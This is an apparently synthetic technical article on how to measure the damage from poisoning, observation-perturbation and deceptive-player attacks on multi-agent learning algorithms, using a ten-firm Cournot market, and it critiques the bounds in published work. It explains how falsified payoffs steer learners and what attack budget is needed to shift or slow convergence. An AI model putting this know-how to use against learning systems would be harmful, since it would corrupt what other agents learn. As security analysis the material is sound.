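# Measuring the damage from attacks on learning agents: equilibrium shift, stability, utility and welfare

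## Learning agents, attacks on them and what can be measured

Multi-agent learning is the study of players that repeatedly act in a shared environment and adjust their actions to the payoffs they receive. Examples include pricing programs on a retail platform and the turbines of a wind farm, each of which slows the wind for the turbines behind it. Because every player's payoff depends on what the others do, an attacker who interferes with one player can change what all of them learn. Much of the theory concerns security, specifically how small an attack can be and still succeed. How much harm a successful attack does, and to whom, is a separate question, and researchers use several measures of that harm, which do not always agree.

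### Repeated play in a market

The standard everyday example is Cournot competition, in which several firms sell the same good. In each round every firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm usually does not know its rivals' costs or plans, so it has to learn from its own results. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes this learning as a loop: the agent picks an action, observes a payoff, updates its strategy and starts again. A player that does this is a learning agent. If it observes only the payoff of the action it took, and never what another action would have earned, it learns from "bandit feedback".

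Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, ran their experiments on a market of this type, and their ten-firm version is small enough to work out by hand. Firm i chooses an output x_i between 0 and 50. Each unit costs 1 to make and sells for 10 − 0.05X, where X is the total output of all ten firms. The firm's utility, meaning the true payoff it receives, is its profit for the round:

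$$u_i(x) = x_i(10 - 0.05X) - x_i$$

A best response is the action that earns an agent the most, given what the others do:

$$BR_i(x_{-i}) = \arg\max_{x_i} u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

Here x_{-i} stands for the actions of everyone except i. In the market, if the other nine firms together produce Y, firm i does best at 90 − Y/2, as long as that lies between 0 and 50. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which every agent is already at its best response, so that none gains by changing only its own action:

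$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } x_i$$

Setting all ten outputs equal gives x = 90 − 4.5x, so each firm produces 16.36. Total output is then 163.6, the price is 1.82, and each firm earns 13.39 per round.

The firms could earn more than they do at this equilibrium. *Institutional AI* (2026), which uses Cournot markets to study collusion, places the equilibrium typically between perfect competition and the output that maximises joint profit, and the ten-firm market fits this pattern. Firms that took the price as given would produce 180 in total and earn nothing. Firms that agreed to produce 9 each would earn 40.5 apiece, three times the equilibrium profit. The agreement would not hold by itself, since any one firm could raise its output to 49.5 and earn about 122 while the others still produced 9. Because firms in the unattacked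 market earn much less than they could jointly, an attack can in principle make them richer.

Most of the theorems on attacks concern strongly monotone games. Write v_i(x) for the slope of agent i's utility in its own action, which in the market is the profit from a little more output. A game is β-strongly monotone if, for any two sets of actions x and x′,

$$\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\,(v_i(x') - v_i(x)) \le -\beta\,\|x' - x\|^2$$

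This inequality means that when play moves from one point to another, the incentives change to push it back, and the push grows at least in proportion to the distance. A game with this property has exactly one Nash equilibrium. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) derives that β equals the slope of the price line in Cournot markets, which makes it 0.05 here. Yao and colleagues state twice that value, but the matrix in their proof supports the smaller one, and a small example shows that β cannot be larger than 0.05. If one firm produces one unit more and another one unit less, the left side of the inequality is −0.1 and the squared distance is 2, a ratio of 0.05 in absolute value. If all ten firms add one unit each, the ratio is 0.55. The incentives therefore push back eleven times as strongly against this change in total output as against a swap of output between two firms.

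Strong monotonicity matters because algorithms exist whose play provably reaches the equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that the actions actually played approach it. One form of the condition that Yao and colleagues use is

$$E\,\|x^{(t)} - x^*\|^2 \le C^2\, t^{-2\alpha}$$

for all sufficiently late rounds t, where C is a constant and α is the speed. The fastest algorithm they study has α = 1/4, so the bound on the squared distance halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

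Convergence of the average is a weaker property, because average play can reach equilibrium while the strategies that players use from round to round stay far from it. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) takes this gap as its starting point. If all ten firms in the market swing together between outputs of 6.36 and 26.36, their average output is exactly the equilibrium output, but each firm loses an average of 36.61 per round because it loses far more in the high-output rounds than it earns in the low-output rounds.

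Social welfare, finally, adds up the utilities of everyone who belongs to the system. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, write it as

$$W(a) = \sum_i U_i(a)$$

where a is the set of actions played. If the ten firms are the whole system, welfare at equilibrium is 133.9 per round.

### Where an attack enters

In utility poisoning, the attacker corrupts the payoffs that an agent observes while it learns. In the attack that Yao and colleagues design, one firm earns its true profit but observes a different figure, because the attacker has added or subtracted an amount. The attack budget is the sum of the absolute values of these alterations over all rounds. The other nine firms always see their true profits, but they still adjust because the deceived firm changes its output, which moves the price.

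Poisoning can also happen before any agent starts to learn. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) consider agents that compute their policies from a fixed record of past play. An outside attacker rewrites the rewards in that record for all the agents at once, and the agents then adopt the behaviour the attacker wanted.

The attacker may instead be a player. Shah and Marden study a system in which every player except one, the deviant, follows a common learning rule. A stubborn deviant always plays the same action, and a confused one picks at random. Either behavior could come from a fault, such as a jammed turbine, or from an attack. A strategic deviant pursues its own utility. In all three cases, the other players learn from true payoffs, but the deviant's actions have changed those payoffs.

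*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) gives a subtle two-player version of this. An agent with bandit feedback learns which way to move by making small random changes to its action and observing its payoff. If the second player gets a signal correlated with the first player's random changes, it can shift its own action in step with them. The first player then attributes to its own move an effect that came partly from its opponent's. Where the opponent's move does affect the first player's payoff, the first player's estimate of the slope is wrong in a consistent direction. The paper proves that, if the coupling is not too strong, play settles near a different point, even though the second player never tampers with the first player's measurements.

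The remaining kind of attack comes after training. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) add small perturbations to what trained, cooperating agents observe. For example, two agents that must intercept a moving target together may fail because each perceives it in a different place. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction for machine learning in general, separating poisoning attacks during training from evasion attacks, which alter a trained model's inputs during deployment.

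Poisoned payoffs and deviant players can change how agents learn while the agents are still updating. Altered observations can too, since an attacker can introduce them during training, as Andam and colleagues point out. An agent that learned from poisoned payoffs and then stopped learning keeps choosing the wrong action after the attacker has gone. If an attacker instead alters the observations of a trained agent that no longer updates, the agent's rule for turning observations into actions stays the same, and its old behaviour returns once the inputs are clean. A deviant player can also face opponents that no longer learn. When agents have stopped updating, an attack can't shift the speed or end point of their learning, so one can only measure how much worse they perform.

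The kind of attack also affects how payoffs are counted. Utility poisoning produces two payoff records, one of what the agent saw and one of what it earned, and damage can be measured only from the second. A deviant player produces only one record, but the evaluator has to decide whether to include the deviant's own earnings in the total.

### What a damage figure needs

Measuring damage means comparing what happened under an attack with what would have happened without it. Anyone who does this must choose a baseline, a time horizon, a unit and whose outcomes to count, even if they don't state these choices.

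The Nash equilibrium is the usual baseline, and it is a good long-run baseline in a strongly monotone game with a convergent algorithm. In other settings, the agents may not have reached it even without an attack. Learning can cycle or become chaotic, as Bichler and colleagues stress, and some games have several equilibria. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a two-firm market with whole-number outputs that has three equilibria: both firms produce 3, or either firm produces 2 and the other 4. The first firm earns 9 per round when both produce 3, but 6 when it produces 2 and its rival produces 4. Its loss from an attack therefore depends on which equilibrium the firms would have reached without the attack.

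Whether a comparison with the Nash equilibrium detects damage also depends on the learners. In the two-firm experiments of *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), an agent built on a language model gradually moved to the Nash values when its rival was fixed there, but two such agents facing each other ended with prices above the competitive level. If an attack pushed that pair to Nash output, the comparison would show no damage, even if both firms had lost the profit from the higher prices.

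The time horizon matters because learning agents make expensive mistakes early on. The ten-firm formula allows negative prices, and if every firm produces the maximum of 50, each loses 800 in that round. At the equilibrium profit of 13.39 per round, a firm needs about 60 rounds to earn that back. The loss is more than half of a firm's equilibrium earnings over 100 rounds, but less than one percent over 10,000. An attack that only prolongs the early phase can therefore appear to do severe or negligible damage, depending on how many rounds are measured.

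Whether an attack does damage can depend on whose welfare is counted. The agreement to produce 9 units each raises the firms' joint profit from 133.9 at equilibrium to 405, so an attack that brought it about would benefit them. But the buyers' gain, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 669.4 to 202.5. With buyers included, total welfare falls from 803.3 to 607.5. For a similar reason, Shah and Marden also define a residual welfare, which leaves out the deviant player's utility.

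Profit per round is the natural unit in a market, but theorists often rescale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, as Yao and colleagues do in their general results. A single firm's profit in the ten-firm market ranges from −800 to 325. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 turns the loss of the entire equilibrium profit of 13.39 into a loss of 0.012.

Equilibrium shift, the measure that theoretical work on poisoning often uses, is the distance between the point that learning reaches without the attack and the point it reaches under it. It settles the baseline and none of the other choices. Since it compares two resting points, the rounds spent on the way drop out, however many there are and whatever they cost. It gives equal weight to a change in any firm's output, with no decision about whose losses matter. Its unit is a unit of action, here output, and there is no fixed rate at which output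 converts into profit. Three changes to the ten-firm market, all at a distance of 3.16 from the equilibrium, make this plain:

| Change from equilibrium | Joint profit per round | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | Each firm earns 13.39 |
| Every firm produces 1 unit less | 202.5 | Each firm earns 20.25 |
| Every firm produces 1 unit more | 55.2 | Each firm earns 5.52 |
| One firm produces 2.24 more, another 2.24 less | 133.9 | One earns 15.22, one 11.56, the rest 13.39 |

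The same mismatch appears, on a much smaller scale, in a simulation with no attacker. In the two-firm market of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, firms that learned independently ended at an average output of 2.95, which is 0.05 below the symmetric equilibrium output of 3. Their profit was 9.1, slightly more than the equilibrium profit of 9.

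## How far the equilibrium moves

One reason theorists favour equilibrium shift is that it suits their proofs. Write x* for the equilibrium without an attack and x̃* for the resting point under one. The shift is then

$$\|\tilde{x}^* - x^*\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\tilde{x}_i^* - x_i^*)^2}$$

A strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium, so it is clear where to measure the shift from. Convergence guarantees for learning algorithms already use the same distance measure. If the attacked agents behave as if they were playing a second game that also has a single equilibrium, a proof only has to compare the two equilibria.

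### Poisoning one firm

The attack that Yao and colleagues design slides the victim's payoff curve sideways. Suppose firm 1 is the victim. When it produces x_1, the attacker shows it the profit it would have made at x_1 + d, plus a correction Δ that depends only on what the other firms produce:

$$\tilde{u}_1(x_1, x_{-1}) = u_1(x_1 + d,\; x_{-1}) + \Delta(x_{-1})$$

The correction is the same for every output firm 1 might choose, so it doesn't change which output looks best. That output is the true best response minus d, so the firm produces too little when d is positive and too much when d is negative. The attacker sets the correction so that the false profit equals the true profit at this displaced best response. As play settles there, the attacker has to falsify less and less, so the attack budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

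Yao and colleagues prove that the game the ten firms now appear to be playing is still strongly monotone, provided d is smaller than β/L, where L measures how much the curvature of the victim's utility varies. In a Cournot market the curvature is constant, so L is zero and the result holds for any d. An algorithm guaranteed to reach x* in the original game therefore has the same kind of guarantee of reaching x̃* in the poisoned one.

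In the ten-firm market the new equilibrium follows from the best responses. Let the victim produce x and each other firm y. The victim's displaced best response and the true best response of the others are

$$x = 90 - 4.5y - d, \qquad y = 90 - \frac{x + 8y}{2}$$

The second equation gives y = 18 − x/10, and putting that into the first gives x = (9 − d)/0.55. Here are the results for a displacement of 8 in each direction:

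| | No attack | d = +8 | d = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's output | 16.36 | 1.82 | 30.91 |
| Output of each other firm | 16.36 | 17.82 | 14.91 |
| Price | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| Victim's true profit per round | 13.39 | 1.62 | 23.04 |
| Profit of each other firm | 13.39 | 15.87 | 11.11 |
| Equilibrium shift | 0 | 15.19 | 15.19 |

In both attacks the victim's output changes by 14.55 and every other firm's by 1.45 in the opposite direction. Squaring the changes removes their signs, so the measured shift is the same for both attacks. The effects on profit are nearly opposite. With d = +8 the victim loses 88 percent of its profit and its rivals gain, whereas with d = −8 the victim earns 72 percent more than before the attack and its rivals lose.

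A victim can profit from false information here because the information commits it to a high output. Its rivals see the price fall and cut their combined output by 13.09 units, which nearly cancels the victim's increase of 14.55, so the price ends up only 0.07 lower. This is the advantage of a Stackelberg leader, a firm that fixes its output before the others choose theirs. A well-informed firm that kept adjusting to its rivals would not have maintained the high output needed to gain this advantage.

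At d = +8, the victim keeps producing 1.82 units because it sees its true profit of 1.62 there and no nearby output looks better. Given what its rivals produce, its true best response is 9.82 units, which would earn it 4.82, but if it tries that output, the attacker shows it a loss of 1.58.

### The lower bound and the number of firms

The main theorem of Yao and colleagues guarantees a minimum shift:

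$$\|\tilde{x}^* - x^*\| \ge \frac{\beta\,|d|}{\rho}$$

Here β is the strong-monotonicity constant and ρ is the largest amount by which the agents' incentives can change when play moves by one unit of distance. In the ten-firm market these are the two numbers that came out of the earlier comparison between swapping output and changing the total: 0.05 and 0.55. With d = 8 the guaranteed shift is therefore 0.73, about a twentieth of the real one. (With the doubled value of β that Yao and colleagues state, it would be 1.45.)

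Part of the gap, a factor of two, arises because the proof replaces the slope of the victim's own incentive, which is 0.1 in this market, with the smaller β. The rest arises because the bound allows for an attack that pushes play in the direction where incentives resist most strongly, with all firms moving up together or all moving down together. Poisoning one firm mostly moves the victim one way and the other firms the opposite way, and total output barely changes.

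For n firms ρ is 0.05(n + 1), so the guarantee shrinks roughly as 1/n. The shift itself does something else. As long as no firm hits its limits of 0 and 50, solving the best responses for n firms gives

$$\|\tilde{x}^* - x^*\| = \frac{2|d|\sqrt{n^2 + n - 1}}{n + 1}$$

which rises slowly towards 2|d| as firms join the market.

This matters for reading the experiments. Yao and colleagues simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, all using the fastest of the algorithms they study, and attacked firm 1 with a displacement of 10. Over 20 independent runs, the distance from the original equilibrium kept falling without the attack, whereas under attack it levelled off. They report that it levelled off lower in larger markets, and take this as agreement with the theorem. But the main text of the paper gives the displacement as +10 and an appendix gives it as −10, and the sign makes a large difference:

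| Firms | Guaranteed minimum | Shift at d = −10 | Shift at d = +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 18.98 | 17.08 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 19.80 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 19.90 | 1.79 |

With d = +10, the shift falls as the market grows because the victim's output hits zero. Each firm in a market of 100 produces only 1.78 units to begin with, so the attack can remove little output. This effect is unrelated to the reasoning behind the bound. With d = −10, the equilibria move slightly further apart as the market grows, so a decline in the simulations would need another explanation, such as learners that had not yet settled. For a second, slower algorithm, Yao and colleagues call the trend with market size unclear and suggest that their bound may not be tight. The finding that attacked play settles away from the equilibrium seems more solid than the finding about market size.

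The same caution applies to the comparison between games. In a Tullock contest, players spend effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. The guaranteed shift in these contests falls as n^(−5/2), much faster than in Cournot markets, and Yao and colleagues conclude that Cournot games are clearly more vulnerable. Part of the difference is real, because the attack on a contest only works for displacements that shrink as players join. The rest is a difference between two lower bounds, and in a Cournot market of 100 firms the lower bound already understates the shift by a factor of about 200.

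As the market grows, bystanders also account for less of the distance. With d = −10 again, the nine bystanders in a ten-firm market account for 8 percent of the squared distance, and the 99 bystanders in a hundred-firm market account for 1 percent. The distance is therefore a poor measure of the harm to bystanders, because each one's output falls by one ninth and its profit by 21 percent whatever the size of the market.

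Yao and colleagues also consider an attacker who poisons every firm. In Cournot markets, such an attacker can push the equilibrium in any direction. Yao and colleagues also describe a large gain in distance, from the order of 1/n to a constant, but the 1/n figure is only a loose guarantee for a single victim. By the exact formula, poisoning one firm in the ten-firm market already shifts the equilibrium by 1.9 times the displacement, and no combination of victims yields more than twice the displacement. Extra victims give the attacker control over direction, and some directions require larger displacements. For example, lowering every firm's output by one unit and moving 2.24 units of output from one firm to another are both shifts of 3.16, but the first takes a displacement of 5.5 at each of the ten firms and the second takes 1.12 at each of two.

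### Distance in units of utility

Exploitability replaces distance between actions with money left on the table. It adds up what each agent could gain by switching alone to its best response:

$$\text{Expl}(x) = \sum_i \left[\max_{x'_i} u_i(x'_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\right]$$

The agents' combined gain from each switching to its best strategy while the others keep theirs is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses the sum of these gains, *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) the average, and *Nash without Numbers* (2026) the largest single gain, so readers need to convert figures from different papers before comparing them.

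In the ten-firm market, a firm that misses its best response by d units gives up 0.05d² in profit per round. The victim misses by 8 in both attacks and gives up 3.2, while the other nine firms are at their best responses and give up nothing. Exploitability is therefore 3.2 in both cases, or 0.32 when averaged over the ten firms, and it distinguishes the ruined victim from the enriched one no better than distance did. These figures use true profits. Exploitability computed from the profits the victim observes would be zero, because the victim is already maximizing those profits.

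Exploitability can mislead because it assumes the other players' strategies stay fixed. At d = −8, the victim could raise its profit from 23.04 to 26.24 by cutting its output if its rivals didn't react, but they would. If the attack ended and all ten firms kept learning, the market would return to its original equilibrium and the victim would earn 13.39. The victim seems to lose 3.2 a round by not cutting its output, but it earns 9.65 a round more than it would at the original equilibrium.

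Exploitability can rise even when every firm's profit rises. If the ten firms kept to the agreement to produce 9 units each, their profits would triple, but each could gain another 82 by breaking it while the others kept to it. Exploitability, the sum of these gains, would be 820, more than 250 times its value for the poisoned markets.

Exploitability is closely connected with damage in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If my opponent can gain by switching to its best response, I stand to lose exactly that amount, so exploitability limits how badly a strategy can do. *Easy as ABCs* gives this as the reason for using it. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls exploitability the standard metric for approximate equilibria and notes that the traditional definition covers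 only the two-player zero-sum case. A market is not such a game, so although the formula can be applied to one, the result can't be interpreted as a limit on a player's losses.

Work on corrupted data still uses this measure. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study agents that compute their behaviour from a fixed record of human preferences between past runs, after an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the record. They measure the result by the "Nash gap", the sum of what each agent could gain under the true rewards by changing its behaviour alone. If the record covers all kinds of behaviour well, their algorithm keeps the part of the gap due to corruption almost proportional to ε. If the record covers only an equilibrium and single-agent departures from it, the bound weakens to the order of √ε. This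 guarantee is useful but limited, because it ensures only that no agent can gain much by changing its behaviour alone. The agents could still earn far less than they would have from clean data if the corruption led them to a worse equilibrium.

### Units, baselines and several equilibria

Equilibrium shift depends on the units used to record actions. Recording every firm's output in thousands turns a shift of 15.19 into 0.015, which is harmless if everybody knows the unit. Mixed units are worse. If the victim reports its output in dozens while the others count single items, the shift drops to 4.53, and the victim's own move falls from 92 percent of the squared distance to 7 percent. A market study can require a common unit, but none exists when one agent sets an angle and another a speed, so the weight of each agent's move in the distance is arbitrary. Exploitability avoids this problem,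 since the victim gives up 3.2 per round however it counts its output.

Euclidean distance also grows with the number of agents. If every firm changes its output by one unit, the shift is 3.16 with ten firms and 10 with a hundred, even though each firm's change is the same size.

Exploration can also keep learners away from a Nash equilibrium when nobody attacks them. In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) analyse agents that choose actions with higher payoffs more often but never stop trying the others. With enough exploration, such agents settle at a quantal response equilibrium, and the paper bounds how far this is from a Nash equilibrium in terms of payoff. For example, an agent with an exploration rate of 1 and two actions, one worth 1 more per round than the other, picks the better action 73 percent of the time and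 loses 0.27 per round on average. Measuring an attack's damage as the shift from the Nash equilibrium would wrongly attribute this gap to the attacker. Hussain and colleagues also cite many results in which learning in general games never settles, and in those cases the shift is undefined.

In the two-firm market with three equilibria, an attack might move play from the equilibrium where the first firm produces 2 and the second produces 4 to the one where the first produces 4 and the second produces 2. The first firm's profit would double from 6 to 12, and the second's would halve. Exploitability would be zero before and after. The equilibrium would shift by 2.83, but an evaluator who assumed that the firms would have reached the second equilibrium without the attack would measure a shift of zero.

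Attackers face the same ambiguity. In *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, Wu (2024) points out that different equilibria can give the agents different values, so it is important for an attacker to make its target the only equilibrium. His dissertation includes a method that does this by making the target action better for each player than any alternative, no matter what the others do. The attacker leaves the payoffs at the target unchanged and alters the rest. If the attack succeeds, the players choose the target in almost every round, and the attacker doesn't have to falsify any payoffs in those rounds.

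### What a shift establishes

Equilibrium shift ignores who gains and who loses, which is also the best argument for using it. In Wu's "game redesign", a designer wants players to adopt certain actions and can alter their payoffs at a cost. The designer may be an attacker, or a benefactor who wants everyone to contribute in a Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which some players normally leave the work to others. Wu observes that the mathematical question is the same in both cases. Yao and colleagues suggest that a social planner could also use their technique to guide a system to a better outcome by influencing one agent. A theorem about equilibrium shift covers all these uses without anyone having to decide whose interests count. That decision would be hard to agree on in the ten-firm market, where firms and buyers want opposite things, but nobody could dispute that the attacker had moved the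 market.

A loose lower bound on the shift may be enough to answer a security question. The algorithms are guaranteed to bring play to the equilibrium, and an attack breaks that guarantee if it keeps the shift above some positive minimum however long the agents learn. Yao and colleagues prove that corrupting one agent's observations is enough to do this. A lower bound of 0.73 shows that the guarantee fails just as well as a true shift of 15.19 does. The looseness matters only if someone reads the bound as a measure of harm.

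Shifting the equilibrium may not benefit the attacker either. Tang and colleagues call the point to which their deceptive player steers learning the "deceptive Nash equilibrium". They give one set of conditions for it to differ from the ordinary equilibrium and another for the difference to favour the deceiver. Their paper also explains how to extend the mechanism to more than two players, so it can be applied to the ten-firm market. Suppose one firm detects a rival's small experimental changes in output and copies half of each. When the rival tries producing more, the price falls by more than the rival's own change would cause, so the rival learns to produce less. The rival ends up producing 11.25 units, and the deceiver's profit rises from 13.39 to 14.24, as does the profit of each of the eight other firms, which did nothing. If the deceiver instead offsets half of each change, the rival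 learns to produce 30 units and the deceiver's profit falls to 11.25. The shift is 5.34 when the deceiver gains and 14.24, almost three times as large, when it loses out.

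## Slower convergence and accumulated error

Equilibrium shift is zero for any attack that ends and lets the agents find their way back, but such an attack may still keep them away from the equilibrium for a long time. Accumulated error measures this delay by adding up, over all rounds, how far play was from the original equilibrium x*:

$$\text{Err}_p(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E\,\|x^{(t)} - x^*\|^p$$

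T is the number of rounds, and the power p, usually 2, sets how heavily large distances count. The expectation E averages over the random experiments agents make while learning.

### An attack that stops

Suppose the attack that displaces the victim's best response by 8 in the ten-firm market stops after 1,000 rounds. All ten firms then observe their true profits again, and the attack affects only the outputs from which they resume. They return to x* as long as their remaining adjustments add up to enough to cover the distance. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) has a similar result for players who sometimes depart from a common learning rule. Play should still converge to the set of Nash equilibria if the departures add up to a finite total.

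Recovery can take much longer than the attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that the firms sit at the poisoned equilibrium for all 1,000 attacked rounds and then close a fraction 1/t of the remaining gap in each round t. Their distance from x* falls from 15.19 to 1.52 by round 10,000 and to 0.15 by round 100,000. Over a million rounds, with p = 2, the attack and the recovery each add about 230,000 to the accumulated error. With p = 1, which gives small distances relatively more weight, the attack adds about 15,200 and the recovery about 105,000.

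### Degrees of success

Yao and colleagues use accumulated error to grade attacks. If an algorithm brings play towards the equilibrium at speed α, so that the expected p-th power of the distance falls at least as fast as t^(−pα), its accumulated error without an attack grows no faster than T^(1−pα). They call an attack γ-successful, for some γ between 0 and 1, if the accumulated error over long horizons grows at least as fast as

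$$T^{\,1 - p\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds at γ = 1, as it would under a permanent shift, and at the ordinary rate at γ = 0. For values in between, it grows faster than the ordinary rate, but play may still end at the original equilibrium.

An algorithm is "absolutely robust" to an attacker with a given budget if that attacker can't succeed for any γ above 0. Yao and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the convergence rate stays the same, which is stricter than requiring the equilibrium to stay where it is. The definition still allows a good deal of harm. If an attack makes the firms take ten times as many rounds to get within any given distance of the equilibrium, the algorithm still counts as absolutely robust, because the accumulated error rises by a constant factor and its exponent doesn't change.

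The thousand-round attack also doesn't count as a success, because with p = 2 it adds a nearly fixed amount however long the market runs. A successful attacker has to poison more rounds when the horizon is longer. Yao and colleagues construct an attack that poisons the first T^(1−pα(1−γ)) rounds and then stops. For γ below 1, those rounds make up a smaller share of the total as T grows.

The fastest algorithm they study, called MD-SCB, has α = 1/4 with p = 2. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, designed it and showed that its speed is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. An earlier lower bound rules out anything faster even for a single learner with no opponents, if it observes only its own payoffs. For this algorithm and a million rounds, the attack has the following size, ignoring constants:

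| Degree of success γ | Rounds attacked | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 31,600 | 5,620 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The accumulated error is of the same order as the number of rounds attacked.

### Two thresholds for one algorithm

The budget an attacker needs depends on which kind of harm is being measured. Yao and colleagues express the attack budget as T^ρ, where T is the number of rounds, and give lower and upper bounds on the ρ at which an attack becomes possible. They prove that MD-SCB withstands the attack when ρ is below the lower bound, and that their own attack succeeds when ρ is above the upper bound.

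| Harm | Budget exponent ρ | At α = 1/4 | Budget over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shift | 1 − α to 1 − 2α/3 | 0.75 to 0.83 | 32,000 to 100,000 |
| Any slowdown | 1 − 3α to (1 − 2α/3)(1 − 2α) | 0.25 to 0.42 | 32 to 316 |

Ignoring constants again, an attacker who can falsify payoffs by a total of 1,000 over a million rounds is much too weak to shift the equilibrium permanently, but has three times what it needs to slow learning down. An evaluator could call MD-SCB robust or fragile against this attacker, depending on whether they define harm as a permanent shift in the equilibrium or as slower learning.

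Yao and colleagues say that their bounds for a permanent shift are not tight. They leave open which attack needs the least corruption of feedback, which algorithm is most robust, and whether an attacker gains from seeing the algorithm before designing the attack. The upper bound, at least, can be lowered. In the ten-firm market, the false profit differs from the true one by exactly 0.1 × |d| × |e|, where d is the displacement and e is the gap between the victim's output and its displaced best response. With a displacement of 8, the corruption is 0.8 for every unit of the gap. The expected squared gap falls at least as fast as t^(−1/2). Since an average can't exceed the square root of the average square, the expected gap falls at least as fast as t^(−1/4), and total corruption over T rounds grows no faster than T^0.75.

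The paper's proof gives T^0.83 because it treats rounds in which play is unusually far from the poisoned equilibrium separately and assumes the maximum alteration in each. This separate treatment is unnecessary because the paper's own inequalities already limit the alteration to a constant multiple of the distance. The shorter argument therefore works beyond Cournot markets and lowers the upper exponent to 1 − α, matching the lower exponent. If the guarantee for MD-SCB holds as stated, this settles the exponent for a permanent shift and resolves the three open questions as far as exponents are concerned. The same argument lowers the upper exponent for a slowdown from 0.42 to 0.375, which reduces the corresponding figure over a million rounds from 316 to 178.

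For slowdowns, a gap remains between the lower and upper figures, which assume different attackers. The guarantee for MD-SCB assumes a limit on how much of the budget the attacker has used by each round t. At ρ = 0.25, that limit is about 6 by round 1,000 and 32 by round one million. The attack that sets the upper figure uses its whole budget in the first 1,000 rounds. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker with a budget of 32 only if the attacker spreads it out rather than using it all at the start.

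### Speed against robustness

MD-SCB's step size shrinks as t^(−φ), and a larger φ makes it more robust but slower to converge. A larger φ helps because a firm with bandit feedback learns from small random changes in its output, which can magnify errors in the profit it observes. To estimate which direction raises profit, the firm divides the observed profit by the size of the change. If an attacker adds 0.1 to the observed profit, the estimate is off by 0.1 when the change is one unit, but by 1 when the change is a tenth of a unit.

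The size of these experiments shrinks as t^(−(1−φ)/2). With φ = 0.5, they fall to about 3 percent of their original scale after a million rounds. With φ = 0.9, they fall only to about half. Fast convergence requires small experiments, because a firm that keeps varying its output by large amounts can't stay close to the equilibrium. But small experiments magnify false payoffs. For the three settings that Yao and colleagues simulate, their bounds give these figures:

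| φ | Speed α | Squared distance after a million rounds, no attack | ρ for a permanent shift | ρ for any slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.016 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.87 |

The last column favors slow algorithms. Absolute robustness compares an algorithm's speed under attack with its own speed when nobody attacks, so a slow algorithm has less speed to lose. An algorithm that fails this stricter test can still end up closer to the equilibrium than one that passes. Suppose the attacker's budget grows as T^0.5. The slowest setting is absolutely robust to this attacker, and its squared distance from the equilibrium is about 0.25 after a million rounds. The fastest setting is not absolutely robust, but by the same bounds its squared distance under attack is at most about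 0.03.

The benchmark also depends on what the agents can observe. In two-player zero-sum games where players see only their own payoffs, the best high-probability rate at which exploitability can fall is t^(−1/4). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives an algorithm that reaches t^(−1/2) when players also see their opponent's actions. An attack that slowed this algorithm to t^(−1/4) would halve its exponent, but the algorithm would still match the best rate possible for players who see only their own payoffs.

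A designer who knows the attacker's exponent ρ in advance can choose φ to suit it. Yao and colleagues show that with φ = (2/3)(ρ + 1/2) the squared distance falls as T^(−2(1−ρ)/3), so play converges for any ρ below 1. For ρ = 0.5 this gives a squared distance of 0.01 after a million rounds. For ρ = 0.9 it gives 0.4, and reaching 0.1 would take about 10^15 rounds, which is longer than any market will run. Choosing φ this way slows convergence even if the attack never comes.

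Slower algorithms don't always have stronger robustness guarantees. Yao and colleagues also study MAMD, an older algorithm with a speed of at most α = 1/6. Their proof that its fastest setting resists a permanent shift covers only budgets below T^0.67, compared with T^0.75 for MD-SCB. Slowing MAMD further lowers this proven limit towards T^0.5. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't show the trade-off between speed and robustness for permanent shifts under MAMD. The lower limits may mean that MAMD is less robust, or only that the proof is looser.

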